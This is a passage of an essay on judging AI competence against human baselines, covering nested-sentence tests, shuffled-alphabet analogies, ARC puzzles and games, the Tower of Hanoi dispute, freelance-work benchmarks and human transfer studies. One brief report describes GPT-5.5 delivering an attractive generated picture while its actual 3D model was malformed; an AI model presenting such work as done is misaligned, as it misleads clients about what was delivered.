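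Hardt tested more recent models on sentences with up to four embedded clauses. After a sentence such as "The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy", the model had to answer "Who hit who?" Some versions of the test began with five solved examples with the same number of embedded clauses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Solved examples | One embedded clause | Two | Three | Four |
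|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 84.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 54.5 | 35.5 | 11 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 100 | 88.5 | 58 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 84.5 | 64 | 53.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 76 | 46.5 | 21 | 9.5 |

A researcher who gave no examples would conclude that Llama 3 70B was better than GPT-4 at deep embedding, but with five examples GPT-4 did much better. The scoring may also have been an obstacle, since Hardt accepted only answers that matched the expected wording exactly. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, scored 0.5% even on the simplest sentences.

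GPT-4 could have answered these questions with a shortcut, since the right nouns were always the two just before the verb. Hardt therefore asked about the next clause out, where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Without examples, GPT-4 got 16.5% right with two embedded clauses and none right with four. With 25 examples, it got 99.5% and 84% right. It still did fairly well when Hardt varied the number of words in each noun phrase, so that counting back a fixed number of words would not work. With three embedded clauses and 15 examples, it answered every question correctly.

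People find sentences with even two embedded clauses nearly incomprehensible, so GPT-4 probably does much better than they would. But Hardt's evidence about people comes from earlier studies and a small informal survey, and no group of people worked through the same 25 examples. It is also harder to believe that 25 examples merely orient a model to the task. They all had the same depth as the test sentence, so GPT-4 might have learned a pattern for that depth from them. A test with shallow examples and deep questions would help settle this. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may well need fewer examples.

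### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on several tests of analogy. One test used strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, then pqrs should change to pqrt, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet.

Martha Lewis and Mitchell suspected that the model depended on its familiarity with the alphabet, so they made up new ones. In some they changed the order of a few letters, and in others they replaced letters with symbols such as % and &. If b and u trade places, for example, the alphabet starts with aucd, and b comes right after t. So if auc changes to aud, rst should change to rsb. Mitchell reports that people solved such problems about as well as the originals, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell found a similar pattern in most of their tests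 with number grids and short stories.

Webb and colleagues replied that the obstacle was counting. To solve the altered problem, a model has to find a letter's place in an unfamiliar list and count from there, and it could fail at this even if it had identified the analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it handled the new alphabets.

Whether this is a fair excuse depends on what the test is for. Counting is part of the task if the test is meant to show whether a model can follow an unfamiliar order. But if the test is only about analogy, a computer can reasonably do the counting, as long as the model still has to find the rule itself. A simple check is to ask the model which letter follows t in the new alphabet, with no analogy involved. If it answers correctly but still gets rst wrong, trouble finding the next letter cannot be the explanation.

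The form of the question also matters for later models. The grid puzzles in Mitchell's experiment were a simpler version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test of abstract reasoning. A pre-release version of o3 scored 87.5% on 100 puzzles from the full test when it received the colours as numbers, but Mitchell notes that models do much worse when the same puzzles are shown as pictures. A researcher would have needed both formats to avoid underestimating o3's ability to find rules or missing its weakness in vision.

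### When an excuse is earned

If defenders of a model can blame every failure on an auxiliary factor, no failure counts as evidence against its competence. Any two tests differ in countless ways, so they can always find such a factor. If the model fails without examples, they can say that it needed five, and if it fails with five, that it needed 25 or different wording. Meanwhile, they treat every success as a sign of competence. Anyone who can choose the test conditions after seeing the results can credit any system with any competence. People can defend human understanding just as easily, blaming one mistake on haste and the next on an ambiguous question, even though some human errors recur when researchers retest the same people.

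Help can also make a system seem more competent than it is. In 1904 a German commission concluded that a horse called Clever Hans, who answered questions by tapping a hoof, could do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans was using slight changes in the questioner's expression as a cue to stop tapping. A researcher who tries one prompt after another until a model gives the right answer may be supplying the answer in a similar way.

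These problems call for a stricter rule for both people and machines. A failure should be blamed on an obstacle only when removing that obstacle restores performance. This rule excuses infants, who showed some knowledge of gravity once they no longer had to use their hands. It does not excuse chimpanzees, because Nim still did not learn grammar when sign language removed the need for speech. The rule largely excuses GPT-4's failures on the innermost clause but not those of Llama 3 70B, at least if the supposed obstacle is a lack of examples.

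The rule works best if researchers name the obstacle before they remove it and check that removing it does not give the answer away. They can check this by giving the same help to a system that probably lacks the ability. In Hardt's experiment, the five examples that raised GPT-4's score at the greatest depth from 19.5% to 84.5% lowered Llama 3 70B's from 45.5% to 9.5%. So the examples did not give the answer away to every model that received them.

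Failures still count as evidence under this rule, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that people or machines that understand fail a confusing test 60% of the time but a clear version only 5% of the time, while those that do not understand fail both 90% of the time. Failing the confusing test is then 1.5 times as likely without understanding as with it (0.90 ÷ 0.60). Failing the clear version is 18 times as likely (0.90 ÷ 0.05), so it is much stronger evidence against understanding. Success on the clear version is 9.5 times as likely with understanding as without it (0.95 ÷ 0.10). But if the clearer wording reveals the answer, so that 90% of those without understanding also succeed, that ratio drops to about 1.06 and success provides almost no evidence of understanding.

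Chomsky's explanation that limited memory causes human readers' errors has to pass the same test. In a study by Gibson and Thomas, people read sentences like "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", which lacks a verb saying what the nurse did to the patient. They found such sentences as acceptable as complete ones, even though they could look back at the text, which they had been told to read only once. In a version by Christiansen that made looking back impossible, people preferred the sentences with the missing verb. Easing the load on memory seems to have helped, but people still misjudged the sentences. GPT-4 did no better than chance on similar sentences when given five examples or fewer, but well above chance with ten. The people in Gibson and Thomas's study had seven practice sentences. To find out whether memory is the obstacle, researchers could give people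 a pencil, plenty of time and the same ten examples.

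## Which people should be the baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions, against which researchers judge a machine. Even after deciding to allow pencils, plenty of time and ten examples, researchers must choose which people to test. Students, grammarians and people who left school at twelve might perform differently on nested sentences, so a machine could do better than one group and worse than another.

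AI researchers often use paid online participants, who are quick and cheap to recruit. Average adults would be a more natural standard for claims about "humans", but recruiting a random sample of the population is expensive. Attentive adults with time and paper are a better test of competence, because they face fewer obstacles. Trained professionals are the people a machine would replace in skilled work. The best individual's performance shows the most that anyone has achieved alone. A group working together can do better still, provided its members recognise the right answer when one of them proposes it. Researchers sometimes use a more generous measure, which counts a problem as solved if anyone in a group solved it alone. A real group would also have to work out which member was right.

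### Three versions of one test

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the coloured-grid test on which o3 did well, has unusually good data on human performance. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 946 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, on the 400 harder puzzles from ARC's first version. Each worker received five puzzles and had three tries at each. About a third solved every puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none.

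The table compares these workers with two people who tested a private set of puzzles for the makers of ARC. The last column gives the verdict on a late-2024 preview of o3. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that this preview scored 76% on its cheaper setting.

| Baseline | Score | o3 preview, at 76% |
|---|---|---|
| Average online worker, one try | 47.8% | Ahead |
| Average online worker, two tries | 60.2% | Ahead |
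| Average online worker, three tries | 64.2% | Ahead |
| Two individual testers | 97% and 98% | Behind |
| Puzzles solved by at least one of about ten workers | 98.8% | Behind |

The comparison is rough because the workers, the testers and the model had different sets of puzzles. The workers' set was probably the easiest, so they might have done worse on the model's set. Even so, the model's 76% can count as better than people or much worse, depending on which group is the baseline. The best models now score 98.5% on this version, so there is little left to dispute.

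The second version, ARC-AGI-2, is harder. Its public leaderboard gives people a score of 100% because two or more people solved at least part of each puzzle, but nobody is known to have solved the whole test. Chollet and colleagues report that 66% of attempts succeeded, or 75% when they averaged by puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from a chart in their paper that people averaged 53% or less on the set used to rank models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, which is about level with the average participant by that estimate but only about half the leaderboard's human score. GPT-6.2, from November 2026, scored 95.8%.

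The current version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small video games without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the games, the best model scored 0.5%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

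People again officially score 100%, which again means that at least two testers beat each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for 25 public games. All ten people who tried one of the games beat it, but only two of the twelve who tried another did. Altogether, testers beat the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The hidden games that the foundation uses to rank models are harder, so people probably beat them less often.

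The 100% is also a result of how the foundation chose its games. About ten people tried each candidate, and the foundation rejected or revised any game that fewer than two of them completed. Suppose that only one person in five can beat a certain game. The chance that at least two of ten testers beat it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.62

so the game would probably pass. "Humans can solve every game" is true in the sense that for each game there are people who can. It doesn't follow that a typical person can solve most of them.

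A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it takes and is not the share of games it wins, so GPT-6.2's 100% is not comparable with the 42%. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the model earns (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap, so taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. Later levels count for more, so a player who matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

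The baseline h is the median among the people who completed the level. Those who got stuck have no effect on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, which means that it beat the typical successful player. It would have beaten the typical participant by more. (This was with a setup that preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next. When it could only carry forward written notes, its best score was 62.7%, a reminder that the conditions for machines matter as well.)

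The choice of baseline matters most when a model scores between the average person and the pooled result. In March 2026 models were far below any reasonable human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, and by November the best ones were above the typical successful player. A critic arguing in March that models lacked an ability most people have could have made the point with the 42% figure. Citing 100% exaggerated the gap and made human failure look rarer than it is.

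### Effort, pay and missing details

The people who failed at ARC-AGI-3 may not have tried for long. Participants could spend 20 minutes on a game before the organisers prompted them to stop, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* points out that under a similar scheme in the earlier tests, participants could earn the most by abandoning hard puzzles quickly. Some participants in the ARC-AGI-3 study did this, and the foundation excluded the most extreme cases from its analysis.

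The online workers had a different reason to give up. They received $10 for the session and could earn only $1 more, for solving a randomly chosen puzzle. Of the 946 workers, 242 left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average of 64.2% would have been 55.9% if these workers had failed all their remaining puzzles, and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

So these averages describe people who could give up on a hard problem with little consequence. Participants played the games without a scratch pad. Attentive adults with a notebook and plenty of time would probably do better, but the studies don't show by how much. Training might matter less, since Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between success on ARC-AGI-2 and participants' occupation, programming skill or experience with mathematics.

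Small samples add more uncertainty. Six of ten people beat one of the public games. If they were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the population's success rate would run from about 26% to 88%. Averaging over many games gives a much more reliable figure for the whole test, but not if the same kinds of people are missing from every panel.

ARC is still better documented than most tests. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist covering sampling, recruitment, pay and reporting. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support many claims of "super-human" performance. Samples were often small and made up of people who were easy to recruit, and researchers often did not make clear how they had instructed or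 paid participants.

*HumanVQA* (2026) reports a narrower audit of 101 tests for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline. Of those, only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution, although both affect how well people can see a picture. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, developers should state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why.

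If papers described their human participants in more detail, readers could often tell whether a baseline is useful for a given argument, though researchers would still have to decide whom to test. A score attributed only to "humans" could come from three of the researchers' colleagues or from 300 people hurrying through a survey. Failures by the survey group would be weak evidence that people who understand a problem often get it wrong.

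### People outside the usual samples

All the ARC studies used people who were willing to solve abstract puzzles for money. The people who tested the games did so at a centre in San Francisco, and most of them had presumably spent years answering test questions at school. It is easy to mistake the effects of that practice for a feature of human reasoning.

In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed people in remote parts of Uzbekistan, many of whom had never been to school. His book *Cognitive Development* (1976) describes how he gave them syllogisms, problems in which a conclusion follows from two statements. In one, he told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many of the unschooled peasants declined to answer. One replied that he had only seen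 a black bear, and added, "We always speak only of what we see." People from the same region with a little schooling usually gave the expected answer.

Luria thought that schooling and new forms of work had changed how people reasoned. The peasants did better when a syllogism concerned something familiar, such as where cotton grows, so they could evidently draw conclusions from general statements. But they resisted treating a stranger's statement about distant bears as a fact to reason from. "I don't know, I've never been there" would count as a wrong answer on an AI test, though it is often a sensible answer in ordinary life.

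Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole later studied similar refusals in Liberia. In *Modes of Thinking and Ways of Speaking* (1977), Scribner describes telling a Kpelle farmer that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asking whether Mr Smith is a Kpelle man. The farmer said that he could answer if he knew Mr Smith in person, but he did not know him. He could plainly consider a hypothetical situation, even though he refused to answer the question. Scribner found that when villagers justified an answer using the statements in the problem, the answer was nearly always right.

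Scribner and Cole also wanted to know whether literacy or schooling made the difference. The Vai people of Liberia have their own script, which many learn at home. *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reports that attending school affected how people dealt with syllogisms, but knowing the Vai script made little difference. School seems to teach people to answer such questions from the given words alone.

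A later experiment tested this explanation more strictly by removing the supposed obstacle. In *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005) gave syllogisms to adults in Brazil who had little or no schooling. The participants reasoned from the premises more often when told that they described another planet. The hint contained no information about the right answers, so the participants must have had more logical ability than their answers without it suggested.

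The peasants are therefore counterexamples to the premise that people who understand a domain can handle irrelevant changes to its problems. Moving the bears to a place the listener has never seen doesn't change the logic. But the peasants would be a strange baseline for a language model, because its training text is full of textbook syllogisms and it lacks their habit of speaking only about what they have seen. If it failed on the bears, the failure would need a different explanation.

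In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argue that the people psychologists usually study are often unusual by world standards. They cite an analysis of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from countries with 12% of the world's population. The participants were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. One example of how such people can differ from others is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has them pointing outwards. American students needed one line to be about a fifth longer for the two to look equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari hardly experienced the illusion.

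In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and others in Henrich's group gave OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey and compared the answers with those of people in 65 nations. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the models' (a correlation of −0.70). The study measured attitudes, which have no right answers, as well as habits of thought. But it suggests that a claim of "human-like" performance may really be about Americans, and a test of reasoning could have the same problem without anyone noticing.

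### Should machines have to beat us?

Some critics think even a fair human baseline is the wrong standard for machines. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus answers the complaint that people also struggle with complex problems: "We have every right to expect machines to do things we can't." A car can outlast a runner, and a calculator does arithmetic reliably. We built computers to do repetitive calculation without errors, so a system that makes human-like errors is often a step backwards.

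The dispute was about *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple's study of reasoning models by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. The best known of its puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a disc on a smaller one. The solution is a short recursive procedure. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, then moves the n − 1 discs on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

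The models had to write out every move, and a single mistake counted as failure. Some did well with six discs but collapsed by eight. Giving them the procedure did not help, and with the largest puzzles they wrote less reasoning instead of more. The Apple team saw signs of a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

People also have trouble with this puzzle. Psychologists usually give adults three to five discs, and in his first essay on the study Marcus conceded that many people go wrong with eight. This may be largely because more discs require more moves, even though the procedure stays the same. Someone who knows the procedure perfectly but makes an unnoticed slip on 1% of moves would complete five discs (31 moves) without error about 73% of the time (0.99³¹), and eight discs (255 moves) about 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵).

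Random slips can't fully explain the models' results, however. A model that solved six discs 90% of the time and made slips at a constant rate should still solve eight about 65% of the time. Lawrence Chan repeated the experiment in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) and found part of the explanation. With nine or more discs, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too much text, gave the correct procedure, and then gave a wrong list of moves without working through it. For 15 discs, the answer was too long to fit within any of the models' text limits.

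Marcus replies that 255 moves were well within the limit, and he has a point. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, which also identified the impossible river crossings, found that models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when researchers led them through the puzzle in stages. Models of that generation were poor at carrying out long procedures by hand.

Chan doubts that this tells us much about reasoning. The same models could explain the solution and write a program to carry it out. Chan admits that he couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake and says he would write a program too. He concedes that models lack "general intelligence" if it requires flawless execution by hand, but by that standard people lack it as well. He is more interested in the kind of intelligence needed to notice when a program would be better.

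Newer systems have largely overcome the practical problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. Each copy received the strategy and the current position and proposed only the next move, and the copies voted until one answer was far enough ahead. Recent models also write their own tools when they can run code. In one setup, GPT-6 Astra approached an ARC-AGI-3 maze by writing a program to find routes, then added others to deal with guards and patrols.

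The million-move solution helps show that Marcus's objection is about reliability. Voting made the system vastly more reliable without giving any copy of the model a better grasp of the puzzle, just as organisations make fewer errors when two clerks check each other's sums. A calculator meets Marcus's standard for arithmetic, though few people think it understands numbers. An accountant who occasionally forgets to carry a one understands numbers but fails the standard. If reliability and understanding can occur separately, "machines should do better than we do" is a good demand to make of a tool but a poor test of whether the tool understands.

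Elsewhere in the same essay, Marcus does raise the question of understanding. He compares the puzzle to a mathematics exam that bans software because the teacher wants to assess students' grasp of the subject. But a teacher who set 255 steps of routine working and failed anyone who made a single slip would mostly be testing stamina. Judging understanding requires the human comparison. If students who can explain the procedure usually fail at eight discs, a model's failure at eight discs is little evidence about whether it can reason.

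Marcus could make a better reply, which is that the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi is all over the web, so a model might recite it, or a program for it, without understanding either. That is a reason to ask the model to explain an unfamiliar variant, such as one in which discs may only move between neighbouring pegs, rather than to ask it for more moves.

### Matching the people to the question

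To judge whether a machine's failure is evidence that it doesn't understand a task, researchers need to compare it with people they know, on other grounds, to understand that task. An overall average is unsuitable because it mixes people who understood and slipped with people who never understood. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, 58% of attempts failed. Suppose that players who don't understand a game never win it. If half the players understood, about 15% of those who did must have failed. If 80% understood, about 47% of them must have failed. At these rates, a machine's failure on one game would be 6.6 times as likely without understanding as with it in the first case, but only 2.1 times as likely in the second.

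Asking people to explain themselves would help separate the two groups. LeGris and colleagues had their workers describe how they solved each grid puzzle. Researchers could pick out those who stated the right rule and count how many still produced a wrong grid. Although this method would miss people who can apply a rule but can't put it into words, it identifies understanding without relying on the final answer. For the Tower of Hanoi, the right baseline would be people who can explain the procedure for any number of discs and then have to write out all 255 moves.

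Other claims require testing different people. Researchers need to test the best individuals before saying that a model is better than any human at something. If they want to say that it performs like a typical adult, they need something close to a random sample of adults, and they should name the country it came from.

Anyone deciding whether to use a machine should compare it with whoever would otherwise do the work. That may be a specialist who also makes mistakes, a tired employee at the end of a shift, or nobody. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to freelance computer work. The benchmark contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. One client wanted a new design for an engagement ring, and another wanted a minute-long animated advertisement for a tree-care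 company.

Human judges compare the machine's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The score is the share of projects on which the machine's work is at least as good. The best system scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model of that name, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

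Average adults would be a useless baseline here because most people cannot model a ring in three dimensions. A machine could easily beat them and still produce nothing a jeweller's client would accept. Professionals are the right comparison, but their expected score is slightly below 100%, since a second, equally skilled freelancer would sometimes do worse than the first. Giving each project to two freelancers would show how far a score of 41.3% is from what an equally skilled replacement would score.

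A client also needs to know what the failures are like. For a bathroom redesign, the Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. The centre's automated judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human judges put it at 6.3%. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean a machine could take over a whole profession. An employer wanting to replace a staff designer would have to compare the machine with that designer over months of work, including days when the client changes the brief.

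## How far human learning transfers to new settings

Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying what one learned in one setting to another, as when a designer uses old skills to handle a change in a client's brief. Experiments since 1901 have found that people often don't transfer what they know easily. This is evidence against the view that people who understand something can cope with any change that doesn't make a problem harder.

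The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles. The participants made a thousand or more guesses and learned the true area after each one. When they then estimated other areas, all but one had improved more on shapes like those they had practised on than on different shapes. Skill did not even transfer reliably from one size to the next. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 square centimetres but only 3.1 for an area of 42. With only ten guesses at each size, that difference could be chance, but Thorndike and Woodworth found too many such differences for chance to explain them all. Bransford and Schwartz, in *Rethinking Transfer*, quote their conclusion that the mind is "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations".

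Thorndike and Woodworth proposed that practice at one task helps with another only if the two share elements. Learning to add helps with multiplication because multiplying involves adding. Latin helps with French because some of what a student learns in one language is useful in the other. The theory contradicted many educators' belief that Latin strengthened the mind in general. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a student who practised memorising strings of digits until he could repeat far more than the usual seven or so, but who could still repeat only about seven letters.

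The theory's weakness is that almost anything can count as an element. Two problems about splitting up a force share an element if the splitting counts as one, but not if only the objects count. Unless researchers specify the elements in advance, they can explain any result, by finding a shared element when learning transfers and denying that there was one when it doesn't.

Psychologists call transfer near when two settings are alike and far when they are very different. A mechanic who repairs a new model of car with a familiar type of engine makes a near transfer, while a chess player who applies chess strategy to politics attempts a far one. Because settings can be alike in some ways and different in others, *When and where do we apply what we learn* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) replaces this single scale with nine dimensions. Three concern what the person transfers: how specific the skill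 is, what kind of improvement researchers look for, and how much the person has to remember or recognise unaided. The other six concern the setting: the subject, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose of the task, the people present, and the form of the task, such as speech or writing.

### Knowing a solution without thinking of it

How well people transfer what they have learned depends heavily on how much they have to recognise unaided. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave American students a problem about a doctor who cannot operate on a patient's stomach tumour but can use rays. A strong ray would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 4 of 50 students found it without help.

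Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the explosives. The general needs the whole army for the attack, so he divides it into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at the same time. When the researchers told students to use this story, 76% solved the tumour problem.

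Gick and Holyoak then removed that instruction. In their fourth experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two unrelated stories, believing that this part of the experiment was about memory. After a short break, they tried the tumour problem. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of them solved the problem (92%). Only 3 of the other 15 solved it (20%), and probably just one of those three had used the fortress story. Twelve of the 15 said that using the stories had not occurred to them.

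A fifth experiment left out the two unrelated stories, and 43% of its 37 students solved the problem before the researchers mentioned that the story was relevant. By the end, 76% had solved it. Some students had started on the tumour problem before reading about the fortress, but this did not help them notice the connection. In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt repeated the basic comparison and found that students who read the story without a hint did no better than students who had not read it.

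*Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, divides the process into three steps: recognising that some earlier knowledge is relevant, recalling it accurately and applying it. In Gick and Holyoak's study, most students without the hint failed at the first step. They did not recognise that a story about soldiers had anything to do with a tumour. Students had little trouble with the other two steps. Those without the hint remembered about 34 of the story's 43 points, slightly more than those with it, and nearly everyone who received the hint could apply the story.

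Among students who had not read the story, 92% failed. Among those who had memorised it, 80% failed without the hint and 8.3% failed with it. A failure without the hint is therefore only 1.15 times as likely from someone who doesn't know the story as from someone who does (0.92 ÷ 0.80), so it is almost no evidence of ignorance. A failure with the hint is much stronger evidence, because it is about 11 times as likely (0.92 ÷ 0.083). The groups were small, so these ratios are rough, but the difference between them is large.

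A defender of the argument from brittleness could reasonably reply that recognising relevance is part of understanding, and that the hint left the students much less to work out. It narrowed the search to three stories, which a student could try in turn, whereas in ordinary life people must usually find the useful idea among thousands of things they know, without a hint. The students may also have memorised the story without extracting its general principle, and people who do extract the principle transfer it more often. Going from a fortress to a tumour is also a much bigger change than shortening a locker puzzle. So the experiment doesn't refute the claim that people who understand a domain cope with irrelevant changes within it, but it does show that people can fail to use a solution they remember and are able to apply.

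Like a person, a machine that fails when a familiar problem appears in a new setting may know the relevant principle but not retrieve it. Testers can check by asking it to state the principle, then telling it that something it already knows is relevant without saying what. If the machine now solves the problem, it had trouble retrieving the principle. If it can state the principle but still fails after the hint, it has trouble applying it.

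Gemini made a different kind of mistake on the shortened locker puzzle, where it seems to have retrieved a familiar solution that did not apply. Psychologists call this negative transfer, and Gick and Holyoak produced a mild case of it. In another version of their story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The matching treatment is to cut or push a way through to the tumour, but the problem states that the doctor cannot operate. Eight of the ten students who were using the tunnel story suggested something of this kind anyway, compared with five of ten who had read no story. The evidence is weak, because the groups were tiny and the researchers counted suggestions that students later rejected, but it is a human example of an old solution leading people to suggest something the problem plainly ruled out.

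### Arithmetic at the market and at school

The students in the fortress experiments had only just met the idea they failed to use, but people can also fail to transfer skills they use every day. In the 1980s, Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann studied five young street vendors in Brazil. The children were almost always right when they worked out prices for customers, but got only about 74% of the same problems right on a test. The anthropologist Jean Lave found a similar gap among American grocery shoppers, who compared prices very accurately in the supermarket but averaged below 60% on an arithmetic test.

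Five children are too few to support a general conclusion. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities of two goods, so the children could not rely on memorised prices. A customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out 16 rupees for the potatoes, 21 for the onions, 37 in total and 163 in change. In the first two rounds, 95% to 99% of the children got each sale right by their second try, nearly always working in their heads.

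The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the children school arithmetic problems. Only 32% of the children in Kolkata and 15% of those in Delhi could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number. About half could subtract two-digit numbers, although almost all had attended the grade in which Indian schools teach this. The children did no better when the researchers asked similar questions aloud, so reading was not the obstacle.

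Banerjee and colleagues also tested 471 children from nearby schools who had never sold anything. The table gives results from the last round of the study. The market children made real sales, while the school children made pretend ones in a classroom, with a time limit and no paper.

| Task | Market children | School children |
|---|---|---|
| Working out payment or change in a sale | 85% | 10% |
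| Spoken subtraction and division without a context | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about a shopping trip, first try | 36% | 1% |

The researchers designed the word problem to be familiar to both groups. A boy called Vishal goes shopping with 200 rupees. Peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes cost 90, and he buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes. The children had to work out how much money he had left (137 rupees). After a second try, and in some cases a hint, 50% of the market children and 5% of the school children had solved it. Market children who still went to school did almost twice as well on sums without a context as those who had left school, but no better on the word problem.

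Stress, lack of motivation and help at work do not explain why the market children did better at work than on the tests. Encouraging them reduced the stress they reported but did not improve their scores, and paying them for correct answers made no difference. At work, only one of the 400 children in the first Delhi group used a calculator, and 2% had help from someone else at the stall.

Even so, the difference between roughly 97% at the stall and 15% on paper exaggerates the effect of format. Customers questioned a wrong price and gave the child another chance, and in Delhi the researchers accepted rounded answers where a shopkeeper might reasonably round. The two tests also involved different operations, since sellers multiply, add and subtract but rarely need long division. When Banerjee and colleagues asked addition and multiplication questions using the same numbers with and without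 a concrete setting, the market children got 72% right with the setting and 64% without it. School children did slightly better without it, getting 78% right compared with 73%.

The 1% figure needs similar care, because the children had to solve the problem about Vishal without paper. When an earlier group of school children had paper and unlimited time, they got 96% of questions about imaginary sales right. Many used slow methods, such as adding a column of eight 24s to find 24 × 8, which suggests that they knew what multiplication was but had no quick way to do it. Paper did not remove the whole difficulty, though, since this group got only 51% to 69% of pretend sales right.

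In the first Delhi group of market children, only 4% used pen and paper for an imaginary sale of goods from their own stall, but 58% did so for spoken sums without a context. Banerjee and colleagues think that the school format led the children to abandon methods that worked in favour of school methods they had never mastered. Gick and Holyoak's students needed only a hint to use what they knew, but suggesting that a market child think of a bare sum in concrete terms had no detectable effect.

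The two kinds of arithmetic are close in subject, place and time on Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, but distant in purpose and form. Moving a subtraction from a stall to paper does not make it harder for anyone who understands subtraction in general. So either the market children are counterexamples to the first premise or they do not understand subtraction in general. The second seems fair, as long as it doesn't obscure what they do understand. A child who can work out the right change for an unusual order understands prices and change, and could answer many questions about what would happen if the customer bought more or paid with a smaller note.

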